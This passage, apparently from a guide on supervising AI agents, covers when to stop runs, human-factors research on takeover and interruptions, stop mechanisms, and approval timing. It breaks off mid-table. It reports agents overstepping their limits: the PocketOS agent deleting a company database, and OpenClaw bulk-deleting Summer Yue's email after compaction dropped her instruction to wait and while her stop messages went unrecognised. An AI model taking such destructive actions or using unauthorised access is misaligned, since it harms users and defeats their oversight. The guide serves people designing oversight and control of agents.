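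In *AgentTether*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a more selective system on customer service tasks that an agent had already failed. During a new attempt, the system inserts a correction if the agent repeats an identical call, drifts from its goal or tries an unexpected destructive action. It waits between corrections to avoid making too many. Of 83 banking tasks, 13 succeeded only with the corrections and three only without them. Of 14 airline tasks, two succeeded only with the corrections and two only without them. Agents vary from one attempt to the next, so the corrections may not have caused every difference, but these results don't justify assuming that intervening is harmless.

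### Signs that call for a stop or a closer look

Stopping a run immediately makes sense when the next few steps could do much more harm than stopping would, or when the agent has no way to discover its mistake. Most other signs of trouble justify reading the recent steps before deciding whether to stop.

| Sign | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is about to delete, send, pay or publish something outside the instruction | Stop | Later recovery may not undo it |
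| The agent uses a password or access token that nobody gave it for the task | Stop | The possible damage extends beyond the task |
| The agent breaks a limit that the user has set | Stop | The agent may ignore other limits too |
| The agent relies on an assumption that the person knows is false | Stop before the next step that depends on it | The agent may never see evidence against it |
| A command fails once in a test environment | Wait two or three steps | Many recoveries are quick, and the wait does little damage |
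| The agent repeats the same failing command | Look | It may lack a fact that the person can supply |
| The agent makes several edits without testing them | Look | Errors may be building up |
| The run takes longer than usual | Look | Length alone is a weak sign |
| An automated monitor raises an alert | Look, or pause if the agent can change live systems | Most alerts may be false |

The PocketOS agent showed the second sign just before it deleted the company's database. The company should write down in advance how to respond to signs like that, so that the person watching doesn't have to work out p and D while the agent keeps running.

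A closer look should go back further than the latest error message. Zhao and colleagues found that in 62 of 78 failed banking runs, the agent had gone wrong before the point of failure, and the median distance was four required steps. In one run, the agent had to deposit a $25 check before closing an account. It left out the amount, so the deposit failed. It repeated the faulty call and attributed the failure to the account information. A person who read only the last error might have made the same mistake, but could have supplied the missing amount after comparing the call with the task.

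While reading, the person needs to find out what the agent will do next, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the agent will see evidence of its mistake. Stopping is safer if the next step is hard to undo or the agent won't see any evidence. Otherwise, the person can let the agent take two or three more steps and then decide again.

An agent may stop following a correction some time after it resumes. Zhao and colleagues gave agents written guidance before a new attempt and tracked how long they followed it. In 71% of the attempts, the agent had not broken any of the guidance after five steps, but by step 13 that was true of fewer than half. Someone who restarts the customer database run with a new instruction to leave paying customers in the database should therefore also have the software enforce it, and check the run again within about five steps.

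## Giving a person the time and information to take over

Someone who decides to stop an agent also has to do it before the harm happens. That is difficult because people who have only been watching a task are less ready to step in than people who have been doing it. Researchers in industrial control, aviation and driving have studied this problem for more than 40 years.

### Why watching prepares people badly

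Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined automated plants where the operators' remaining job was to monitor the machinery and take over if it failed. Her paper is an argument from earlier studies and industrial experience, not an experiment. She points out that operators lose skills they don't use, yet need those skills most when they take over, because a plant that has just failed is harder to control than one running normally.

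Someone who has to take over a plant in a hurry must also make decisions with very little information about its current state. Operators who ran a process by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but a person taking over in a hurry has no time to prepare this way.

Bainbridge also cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can follow, the person can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

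Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They measured situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists, helped people with a navigation task and then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much situation awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept. The researchers thought this loss most likely occurred because people had gone from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

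If they are right, an engineer should have something to work out while supervising an agent. For example, before opening the results of the customer query, the engineer could write down how many inactive customers they expect. A count of 3,000 is easy to accept without a prior guess, but an engineer who had guessed 2,500 would want to know who the other 500 were.

A third problem is complacency, or checking an automated system less than it needs. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on complacency and finds that it arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Most people who use agents are in this position, because they delegated the task so they could do something else.

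Unlike a chemical plant, an agent can usually be paused while a person reads back through its log to regain their understanding of the situation. But they need time to do this, and the agent must not be causing harm in the meantime.

### Asking for consent or allowing a veto

Under management by consent, the automation proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it, as with an approval gate. Under management by exception, it acts unless a person objects, as when an agent announces that it will send the emails in five minutes unless someone cancels them. The two are adjacent levels on Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, but if nobody answers, the action goes ahead only under management by exception.

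Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well people use the power to refuse. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descent scenarios while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every scenario contained a conflict, in which either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflict and so let the action go ahead, especially when short of time. They did worst when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the instruction, and they were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

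In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, Olson (2001) explains that pilots look at the indications they expect to change. For example, some flight computers delete the route's altitude restrictions when a pilot selects a different landing runway. A pilot who expects only the runway to change checks it, finds it correct and doesn't notice that the restrictions are gone. Pilots can also miss errors on the page they have open. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar numbers.

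An agent's action can also change more than the person approving it expects. Deleting a customer from a database may automatically delete that customer's invoices. An engineer who approves the deletion would probably check the number of customers but not the invoices. The approval request should therefore list everything the action will change, starting with anything the instruction didn't mention.

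All of Olson and Sarter's pilots worked by consent, so the experiment can't show whether a veto would have worked better or worse. But with a veto, the person would still have to spot the same conflicts, and do so before a deadline.

Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied management by exception in a proposed air traffic system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when necessary. They taught working controllers, pilots and dispatchers the future rules, then gave them simulated incidents to resolve together, such as a communications failure or a loss of cabin pressure. Controllers who stepped in early found it hard to justify doing so and added to their own workload. Those who waited had to take over in the middle of a situation that might already be getting worse. Software that flagged exceptions didn't solve this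 problem, because it typically flagged them too early or too late.

The dilemma is milder for most agents because a person can pause a database job, unlike an aircraft in flight. Dekker and Woods also describe automated steel plants in the 1970s, where supervisors didn't know how their actions would interfere with the automatic corrections, so they often let problems grow. Someone watching an agent repair its own mistake may hesitate for the same reason.

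In the earlier customer email example, where wrong emails cost $6,900, requiring consent prevents more loss than allowing a veto. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the list is wrong, so the expected loss is $138. An engineer who looks at the list recognises the mistake 60% of the time. Under consent, the emails wait for the engineer, and the review prevents an average loss of $82.80. Under a five-minute veto, the engineer has only a 60% chance of seeing the notice in time, so the review prevents an average loss of $49.68. Consent is therefore worth $33.12 more, and it is the better choice unless waiting for an answer costs more than that. For notices to inactive customers, a delay of a few hours costs almost nothing.

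A veto makes more sense for actions that are harmful to delay and easy to reverse, such as restarting a payment service that has stopped responding.

### What takeover requests in cars measure

Some automated cars drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle, then signal the driver to take over. Takeover time is the time from that signal, or from the event that calls for a takeover, until the driver responds. It averages around three seconds in experiments.

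Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when the request included a sound or a vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing another task that required them to look away from the road. Age had no consistent effect.

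Some of these differences may reflect drivers' motivation rather than their ability, since a driver with plenty of time has no reason to rush. A short takeover time in an emergency therefore doesn't show that the driver understood the situation faster. The researchers call for more work to separate ability from motivation.

Average takeover times also hide the slowest people, who matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that individual drivers can take much longer than the mean, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. In the combined studies, takeover times varied more when the average was longer, so anything that raises the average probably makes the slowest people even slower.

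In a newer review of research on driver-centred automation, Liang (2025) reports that drivers with more time before they must be in control (a longer time budget) generally take longer to take over but do it better. Liang credits both findings to the 2019 analysis. Martens and Zhang, who co-wrote that analysis, say it examined takeover time and not quality, so the finding about quality needs support from other studies. That finding is plausible, because a driver can grab the wheel before working out where the other cars are.

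The experiments suggest that an agent's urgent alerts should make a sound and that the person supervising it should have practised responding to them. But the drivers' response times don't apply to supervising agents, because a driver can look up and see the road, while an engineer has to read commands, query results and perhaps a list of customers. An engineer may be able to press a stop key in three seconds, but would need longer to discover that 400 of the people on a list pay by annual invoice.

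### A time budget for stopping an agent

A stop takes time in four stages. The person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to act and make the agent stop. A mid-run stop prevents the harm only if

notice + understand + decide + stop < time until the harm

where both sides start when the first sign of trouble appears.

Suppose the agent sends the 3,000 emails in ten batches of 300, one every 20 seconds. The first batch goes out at time zero and is the first visible sign of trouble. The last goes out three minutes later. Each batch reaches about 40 paying customers. The times in the table are illustrative.

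| Engineer's situation | Notice | Understand | Decide | Stop | Total | Batches sent | Paying customers emailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching, and knows these customers | 5 s | 12 s | 5 s | 3 s | 25 s | 2 | 80 |
| Doing other work, gets an alert | 30 s | 60 s | 10 s | 5 s | 105 s | 6 | 240 |
| Away, and must return to the computer | 60 s | 60 s | 10 s | 60 s | 190 s | 10 | 400 |

An instant stop button would save only five seconds for the engineer doing other work. A more specific alert, such as "This batch includes 40 people who have paid in the past 18 months", might cut the time needed to understand the problem from 60 seconds to 10. The total would then fall to 55 seconds, and the agent would send three batches instead of six.

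The company can also slow the agent down. With two minutes between batches, the same engineer could stop it before the second batch, even with the original alert. The whole mailing would take 18 minutes instead of three, which hardly matters to the customers. If the first batch contained only 30 emails, about four paying customers would receive one before the engineer stopped the agent.

The gap after an alert should be long enough for a slow response, not just an average one. If the engineer sometimes takes three minutes, a two-minute gap will sometimes fail. No gap is long enough for an engineer who is asleep, so the software should pause the agent if nobody acknowledges an alert.

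Some actions finish before a person can take over. An agent that hands all 3,000 emails to a mail service in one request may finish in a second or two, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. For plants that can fail within seconds, Bainbridge advises building a reliable automatic response or, if that is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable, not building the plant. For an agent, that means holding the action before it starts or denying the agent access to it.

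### What it takes to make an agent stop

The last stage of the budget can take longer than people expect, because some ways of telling an agent to stop don't stop much.

| Method | What it affects | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the agent a message | Its next decision | The tool call in progress |
| A stop key or stop command | The current response and, in many products, the current tool call | Background processes and some subagents |
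| Ending the agent's processes | Everything those processes were doing on that computer | Work on other computers |
| Revoking the agent's access | New requests that use that access | Requests that another service has already accepted |

Messages are the weakest method. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering*, the documentation for sending its GPT-6 models new instructions while they work, warns that a message doesn't undo earlier actions or cancel tools that have already started. The software's confirmation that it has accepted a message means only that the message is in a queue. In GitHub's Copilot, a message also takes effect only after the agent finishes any tool call it has committed to.

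OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and often control through chat apps, now treats messages in a similar way. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, an ordinary message doesn't interrupt a running tool call. When one arrives, the software skips calls that haven't started if the agent is making them one at a time, but calls launched together all run. A stop command takes a separate route and reports the outcome, whereas asking the agent to stop in ordinary language doesn't confirm that anything has stopped.

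A person taking over also has to deal with subagents, which the main agent starts to handle parts of a task. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* gives a default limit of eight running at once, with no time limit on any of them. Sending "/stop" in the main chat also stops the subagents started from it. For Claude Code, Anthropic's *Interactive mode* lists a shortcut, separate from the Escape key, that ends all background subagents when pressed twice within three seconds. Pressing only Escape may therefore leave some of them running.

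Commands the agent has put in the background can also keep running after a stop. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* tells users to ask the agent to end them. This may not work if the agent isn't following instructions, so the person should know how to end the process directly.

Stopping the agent can leave work half finished. If someone halts the customer run after the third deletion batch, 1,500 customers have lost their records and none has received a notice. If the agent stops while handing over an email batch, it may have no record of whether the mail service accepted the batch. It could then send the same 300 emails again when it restarts.

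The company can reduce both risks by building in safe stopping points, where the work is in a known state and another person could continue it. In this run, they would come after each batch, once the software has recorded which customers the batch covered. The agent should offer both a pause, which lets it finish the current batch but start nothing new, and an emergency stop, which ends everything immediately. The engineer should use the emergency stop if the current batch is itself harmful, even though someone will then have to sort out what happened to that batch.

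Whoever takes over also needs a handover note, a short record of where things stand. The software should build it from its logs, because the agent's own summary may be wrong. If the engineer stops the run during the fourth email batch, the note might read:

- Finished: 3,000 records deleted, and email batches 1–3 sent to 900 people.
- Uncertain: batch 4 went to the mail service at 14:03, with no confirmation yet.
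- Still running: one subagent, which is checking returned emails.
- Next planned action: batch 5, to 300 people.
- Limits in force: don't contact anyone who has paid in the past 18 months.
- Recovery: a backup from 13:40, and the mail service's cancel page.

The uncertain batch deserves attention first, because the engineer may still be able to cancel it. The note lets a person make the urgent decisions while they catch up, but it can't replace the half hour that Bainbridge's operators spent getting to know the state of their plant.

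### How Summer Yue's agent kept deleting email

The last stage failed for Summer Yue, the Meta director whose agent deleted her email in February 2026. News reports and her own screenshots show what happened.

Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and sent it instructions over WhatsApp. Landymore reports in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* that OpenClaw had gained Yue's trust during weeks of use on what she called a toy inbox. Yue then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so.

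The real inbox was much larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the emails filled that space. OpenClaw then compacted the session, replacing the earlier text with a shorter version. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that Yue's instruction to wait was part of the ordinary chat, so compaction could remove it. According to Yue, it did. The agent still had the task of clearing out the inbox, and it began deleting emails.

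The screenshot that Willison describes gives the times of her messages:

| Time | Yue's message |
|---|---|
| 6:00 PM | Asks what is going on and what the agent is doing |
| 6:01 PM | "Do not do that" |
| 6:02 PM | "Stop don't do anything" |
| 6:03 PM | "STOP OPENCLAW" |

The agent kept running commands, including one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later message in which she told the agent that it hadn't stopped "until I killed all the processes on the host". The agent replied that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails" without her approval. The word "trashed" suggests she could have recovered at least some of them.

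About a minute after asking what was happening, Yue understood enough to tell the agent not to do it. She spent the rest of the time trying to make it stop. The OECD recorded that the agent ignored her commands, but there were two separate faults. Compaction removed the instruction to wait. Her later messages probably failed because the software didn't recognise them as stop commands and passed them to the agent as ordinary text.

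According to Tom's Hardware, readers told Yue that OpenClaw had a built-in response to a plain "stop". None of her messages was just that word. Within days, OpenClaw (2026) released a version that also treated "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as stop commands, but only when they were the whole message. The current list includes "stop don't do anything" as well, so all three of her orders would now trigger a stop. A longer message such as "Stop, those are my real emails" still might not, and few people in a hurry will remember which phrases work. A stop button on the phone would be safer if it bypassed the agent and reported whether the work had ended.

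Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and told one questioner that she had become overconfident after the tests. In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) asks what hope there is for everyone else if a specialist can't manage an agent safely. Read-only access to her email would have been a fairly simple precaution for this task, since Yue wanted only suggestions. The agent then couldn't have deleted any messages, even if it forgot her instruction.

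## Fitting the request to the person's own work

People who supervise an agent usually have work of their own. An engineer who receives a request to approve 3,000 deletions may be halfway through fixing a payment error. If the request comes at a bad moment, the engineer can lose their place in the payment code and judge the deletions badly. Researchers have measured both effects, but they used news items, security warnings and puzzles rather than requests from AI agents. The size of the effects may differ for agent requests.

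### What an interruption does to the person

*Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) explains interruptions in terms of ordinary memory. A person has several goals in mind, and the most active one directs what they do next. When they turn to something else, the old goal fades and newer ones compete with it. To resume it, they need a cue they have linked to the goal, such as a half-written line of code. The cue has to be present both when they leave the task, so they can form the link, and when they return.

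People can form that link in the short gap between an alert and the interruption, such as while a phone is ringing. Altmann and Trafton (2004) tested this in *Task Interruption*. Ninety-six students planned missions for simulated tanks, and the software switched them to a radar task 30 times, for 30–45 seconds each. They took an average of 3.8 seconds to make their first action after an interruption, compared with 1.9 seconds between uninterrupted actions.

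Each interruption followed a warning of two, four, six or eight seconds. During the warning, half of the students could still see their task and half saw a blank screen. Students who could see their task returned to it reliably faster only when the warning lasted eight seconds. The evidence is weak, because the difference came mainly from slower returns after a blank screen, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance when the researchers combined all four warning lengths. But it takes little effort to show a request first as a small notice that leaves the person's work visible, so that they can finish a line or write down their next step.

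Thirty delays of 1.9 seconds add up to only about a minute, but the researchers measured only the time to the first mouse click. A programmer may need much longer to rebuild a train of thought. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) reports that people took longer to resume after longer and more demanding interruptions. A person will therefore probably take longer to resume work after a three-minute review of payment dates than after a quick yes or no.

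Losing one's place can be much more serious than losing a few seconds. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit who got a call from an air traffic controller during their preflight checklist. They didn't return to the checklist, took off with the flaps in the wrong position and crashed. An engineer who is interrupted halfway through a list of 400 customers could also skip the rest, so the review page should mark which rows the engineer has checked.

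Interruptions can also cause stress without slowing people down. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people play a human resources manager and answer three sets of 12 emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them with a question every two minutes.

| | No interruptions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
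| Minutes on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress, out of 20 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration, out of 20 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

The times exclude the minutes people spent on the questions, so the interruptions didn't save any time overall. People worked faster between interruptions, partly by writing less, and made no more errors. These were routine emails and each set took only about 20 minutes, so the study can't show whether people could keep up that pace all day. But it suggests that a company can't judge how an agent's requests affect people from output alone, and should also ask the people who answer them.

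### Four ways to deliver a request

McFarlane compared four ways for software to interrupt someone. An immediate interruption takes over the screen at once. With a negotiated interruption, the software announces that something is waiting and the person decides when to deal with it. With a mediated interruption, the software delays the interruption until it estimates that the person is less busy. A scheduled interruption comes at a fixed time.

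In the experiment, 36 people played a video game in which they caught characters jumping from a building. During each four-and-a-half-minute trial, 80 small matching puzzles interrupted them, and the game continued out of sight while they solved each one. The mediated version held puzzles back while many characters were in the air, and the scheduled version released them every 25 seconds.

| Method | Equivalent for an agent's request | Where it did well | Where it did badly |
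|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | A window covers the engineer's work | People solved the puzzles soonest | People made the most puzzle errors and switched tasks most |
| Negotiated | A notice appears and the engineer opens it when ready | People saved the most characters | People solved puzzles later and left more undone |
| Mediated | Software waits for a quiet moment | People played efficiently and left few puzzles undone | People found interruptions hard to predict |
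| Scheduled | Requests arrive together, say on the hour | People switched tasks least | People saved the fewest characters and solved puzzles late |

McFarlane recommends negotiated interruptions, or immediate ones when even small delays matter. This is sensible for approval requests too, because the agent is already waiting and a careful answer usually matters more than a fast one.

The poor result for scheduled interruptions may not apply to office work. Players had to clear every waiting puzzle before returning to a game that had kept running. An engineer's code doesn't change while they answer requests, so answering several together should do less harm.

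Seventeen of the 36 people preferred negotiated interruptions, but five ranked them last. People generally performed better with the method they preferred, so it makes sense to let each supervisor choose, within limits the company sets for urgent requests.

### Waiting for a breakpoint

A breakpoint is a natural pause between two parts of a person's own work, such as the moment after saving a finished function. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, tested whether breakpoints are better moments to interrupt. They first asked 25 people to watch recordings of computer tasks and mark where one part ended and the next began. Another 16 people edited documents, summarised videos and searched the web. A full-screen news item interrupted them at moments predicted to be good (such as just after an edit), at moments predicted to be bad (such as during an edit), or at random.

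Annoyance was 56% higher at the bad moments than at the good ones, and frustration was 49% higher. Some of the difference may come from the video task, where the bad moment was in the middle of a clip and the news item covered the picture. The researchers found no effect on how quickly people resumed their work, but their software recorded times only to the nearest second. Iqbal and Bailey (2005) did find, in a later study called *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, that people resumed sooner after interruptions at well-chosen moments.

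Software can find some breakpoints by itself. *Oasis*, by Iqbal and Bailey (2010), describes a system that monitors what someone does in a program and holds notifications until it detects a breakpoint. Sixteen people used it for about two hours, half of them for programming and half for drawing diagrams. Waiting for a breakpoint reduced frustration by 20% and reaction time by 25% compared with immediate delivery. The average delay was only about 90 seconds.

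The system detected only 59% of breakpoints in programming and 52% in diagram editing. A company can start with events that its tools already record, such as a saved code change, a test run in progress or the end of a meeting. The best event may depend on the request. Participants wanted messages about their current task at small breakpoints, while they still had the details in mind, and unrelated messages at larger ones. A question about the payment code could come after the engineer finishes a function, but one about the customer deletions should wait until they finish the fix.

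### Why busy people give worse answers

A badly timed request can also get the wrong answer. In *How Messages That Interrupt Can Make Us Vulnerable*, Jenkins and colleagues (2016) taught 24 people which permissions a browser extension should never have. The participants then accepted or rejected permission warnings while lying in a brain scanner. In one condition, each warning appeared while they were trying to remember a seven-digit code.

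| When the warning appeared | Warnings disregarded |
|---|---|
| While remembering the code | 22.9% |
| After recalling the code | 8.8% |
| With no other task | 7.4% |

The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance, so waiting until people had finished the memory task removed nearly all the harm. When warnings appeared during the task, the scans also showed less activity in a part of the brain involved in recalling facts, which fits the idea that people couldn't retrieve what they had learned.

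Holding seven digits in mind is unusually easy to disrupt, and people had only a few seconds to answer each warning. But the effect can be much larger than it was in the scanner. BYU Marriott's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings*, a summary from the researchers' university, reports that 87% of people disregarded messages that appeared while they were transferring a confirmation code. *Press accept to update now* found that people were also more likely to accept fraudulent update messages that interrupted a demanding memory task.

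Interrupting a busy engineer could make the gate before the customer deletion less effective. In the earlier example, a wrong list carried an expected loss of $153.60, and an engineer who saw the payment dates had a 60% chance of catching the mistake. In the scanner, people responded properly to 77.1% of warnings during the memory task and 91.2% after it. As a rough estimate, if being busy reduces the engineer's chance of catching the mistake in the same proportion, that chance falls from 60% to about 51%, and the review reduces the expected loss by about $14 less.

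Some alerts shouldn't wait for a better moment. The Register (2016) reports that the researchers thought software updates and backup requests could wait, but that warnings about an insecure connection should appear immediately. Whether an agent's alert can wait depends on whether the agent has stopped. A request to approve a deletion can wait because nothing happens in the meantime, but an alert about emails that are already going out should appear immediately.

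### Acting, asking or staying silent

Some requests aren't worth making at all. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gives a rule for software that is unsure what a person wants. It can act, ask or do nothing. The value of each option depends on p, the probability that the person wants the action:

expected value = p × (value if they want it) + (1 − p) × (value if they don't)

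The software should choose the option with the highest expected value.

Suppose the agent has finished with the customer database and could also remove the same people from a newsletter list. Doing so saves $20 of work if the engineer wants it and costs $80 to repair if they don't. Asking costs $5 of the engineer's attention either way.

| Option | If the engineer wants it | If the engineer doesn't |
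|---|---|---|
| Act | $20 | −$80 |
| Ask | $15 | −$5 |
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 |

The agent should ask when p is between 25% and about 94%. Below that range, doing nothing is better than asking, and above it, acting without asking is better.

If the engineer is busy and an interruption costs $10 instead of $5, the range of confidence in which the agent asks shrinks to between 50% and 87.5%. Raising the lower limit makes sense, since an unlikely suggestion can wait. The drop in the upper limit is more worrying, because the agent would act without asking at a lower level of confidence simply because the engineer was busy.

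That may be acceptable for a newsletter list that anyone can restore. For an action behind an approval gate, the company should remove "act" from the options, so the agent can only ask now, ask later or drop the idea. The rule also depends on a good estimate of p. If the agent is confidently wrong about what "inactive" means, its estimate will fall outside the range for asking.

### Setting a limit on the wait

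A person who is busy now will probably be free soon. Bounded deferral holds a message until then, but if a set limit is reached first, the software interrupts anyway. Achlioptas and Horvitz (2005) work out the best limit in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*.

Over three working days, 113 Microsoft employees had 4,803 busy spells, which lasted 43 seconds on average and mostly ended within a minute or two. Each employee had defined "busy" by which program was open and whether anyone was talking. Two other people, a program manager and a developer, rated video recordings of their own work. The periods they rated as the worst times to be interrupted lasted 21 seconds on average for the program manager and 202 seconds for the developer, so a single limit is unlikely to suit everyone.

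The expected cost of waiting up to time t is

W(t) = (c + f(t)) × g(t) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s) × (−g′(s)) ds

Here c is the cost of interrupting a busy person, f(t) is the cost of delaying the message by t, and g(t) is the probability that the person is still busy at t. The first part covers the case where the software reaches the limit and has to interrupt, so the company incurs both costs. The integral covers the cases where the person becomes free at an earlier time s, so the company incurs only the cost of the delay.

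The result is simpler if a busy person is equally likely to become free in any minute, however long they have been busy. Let λ be that rate. It is then worth waiting another minute as long as

cost of one more minute's delay < λc

The right-hand side is what another minute of waiting saves on average, because it might avoid the interruption altogether.

Suppose the agent asks to delete the 3,000 customers while the engineer is fixing the payment error. Interrupting now costs $15, made up of the $14 lost to a poorer review and $1 of the engineer's time. The engineer's busy spells last 10 minutes on average, so λ is 0.1 per minute and λc is $1.50 per minute.

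For the first 20 minutes, the agent's wait costs $0.20 a minute. After that, a colleague who needs the cleaned database has to stop work too, and the cost rises to $3 a minute. The limit should be 20 minutes, because that is when the cost of the delay passes $1.50 a minute.

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Interrupt immediately | $15.00 |
| Wait up to 10 minutes | $6.78 |
| Wait up to 20 minutes | $3.76 |
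| Wait up to 40 minutes | $5.51 |
| Wait until the engineer is free, however long that takes | $5.79 |

With the 20-minute limit, the software will have to interrupt the engineer about 14% of the time. Most of the saving comes from waiting at all, so an imprecise limit does little harm. If nobody can estimate these costs, a reasonable limit is when the agent's wait starts to hold up other people.

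If the cost of delay never rises, the formula doesn't give a limit. At a steady $0.20 a minute, the software should always wait until the engineer is free, and at a steady $3 a minute it should interrupt at once. A limit is still useful in practice because software can miss the moment when someone becomes free. Iqbal and Bailey suggest limits of about two to three minutes when waiting for a breakpoint of a particular size, based on the typical time between breakpoints in earlier recordings of computer work.

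An agent can also make its request before it needs the answer. In the customer run, the agent has the list of customers its query selects several steps before the first deletion. If it sends the list to the engineer then and continues testing on the copy of the database, the engineer can take a few minutes to reply without holding up the work.

### What the agent should do if nobody answers

Sometimes the limit passes, the software interrupts and there is still no answer. The engineer may be at lunch or have gone home. For an action that needs approval, silence should never count as a yes, since the agent can't tell whether the engineer has read the request and agreed or hasn't seen it. The company should decide in advance what happens next. For the customer deletion, the plan might be:

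- 14:00: The request appears as a silent notice. The agent drafts the customer email while it waits, but doesn't delete or send anything.
- 14:20: The limit passes, and the software sends the engineer an alert with a sound.
- 14:30: The request goes to a second person who knows how the customers pay.
- 15:00: The software saves the state of the run, withdraws any temporary access to the live database and stops the agent.

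Once one person has answered, the software should withdraw the request from the other, so that they don't give conflicting instructions.

An approval that arrives the next morning may be out of date, because some of the 3,000 customers could have logged in or paid overnight. The software should therefore rerun the query when the agent resumes, to check whether the approved list has changed. It should also close any open database transaction before a long wait.

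When waiting would do harm, as with a failed payment service, the company should approve a limited, easily reversed fallback in advance, such as switching to a backup. The agent can use the fallback if nobody answers, but anything beyond it still needs a person's approval.

Counting unanswered requests is also useful. If many go unanswered at the same time of day, the company can move the agent's work or find someone else to cover those hours. If one person leaves many unanswered, that person may be getting too many to read.

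### How many agents one person can supervise

People who run several agents have to divide their attention among them. Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can control the fan-out, and estimate it as

fan-out = run time without attention / attention time + 1

If an agent runs for 12 minutes on its own and then needs 3 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 12 / 3 + 1 = 5. The person attends to one agent while the other four work, and each agent needs attention just as the person finishes with the previous one.

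This works only if the agents take turns perfectly. In practice, two will sometimes need attention at once, and one has to wait. The table uses a standard queueing model in which run times vary randomly around 12 minutes and attention times around 3 minutes.

| Agents | Average wait for attention | Share of the person's time spent on agents | Agents working at any moment, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
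| 3 | 1.4 min | 55% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.4 min | 69% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 3.7 min | 80% | 3.2 |
| 6 | 5.4 min | 88% | 3.5 |
| 8 | 9.8 min | 97% | 3.9 |

With five agents, an average of 3.2 are working at any moment, instead of the four the fan-out formula predicts. A sixth agent adds only about a third of an agent's work and makes all of them wait longer. If the times vary less than the model assumes, the waits will be shorter.

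Besides queues, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) counted two other sources of delay in research on people controlling several drones. Operators take time to get reoriented to a drone, and a drone waits when the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Both delays apply to agents too. If an engineer needs one extra minute to remember what each agent was doing, attention time rises to 4 minutes and the fan-out falls from 5 to 4. With five agents, the average wait rises from 3.7 to 6.5 minutes.

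The engineer can save some of that minute by writing down what to check next before leaving an agent, such as "compare the new count with 2,600". The software should show that note when the agent next needs attention, along with what has changed since. It should also sort requests by how serious a delay would be rather than by age, and move any alert about harm in progress to the front.

The formula also assumes that supervising agents is the person's whole job. An agent that needs 3 minutes of attention after every 12 minutes of work makes 32 requests in an eight-hour day, which take 96 minutes to answer. An engineer with the 15-minute daily budget from the earlier example could answer only five of those requests a day, too few to supervise even one such agent.

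The most useful way to raise the fan-out is to let agents work longer between requests, where that is safe. If they ran for 27 minutes instead of 12, the formula would give 10 agents. If the engineer instead cut each review from 3 minutes to 1, it would give 13, but the formula doesn't account for mistakes. A person who only glances at each request can appear to supervise more agents while catching fewer of their errors, so a company should base the attention time on how long a proper review takes.

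Scheduled reviews can protect longer stretches of the engineer's own work. McFarlane suggests, for example, that eight software agents searching for relevant information while an operator steers a drone could report every 15 minutes instead of whenever they find something. If the engineer reviews requests every 30 minutes, an agent that stops after 12 minutes to wait for an answer sits idle for the next 18. That delay is often acceptable in exchange for half an hour of uninterrupted work, provided that urgent alerts can still get through.

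## Testing whether the oversight still works

A reviewer who answers every request on time may still approve harmful ones. Oversight can also get worse as requests multiply or the reviewer comes to trust the agent. A company therefore has to keep checking whether its reviewers notice problems early enough to change the outcome.

### Six measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
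| Catch rate | Planted harmful requests refused ÷ planted harmful requests shown | 6 of 20, or 30% |
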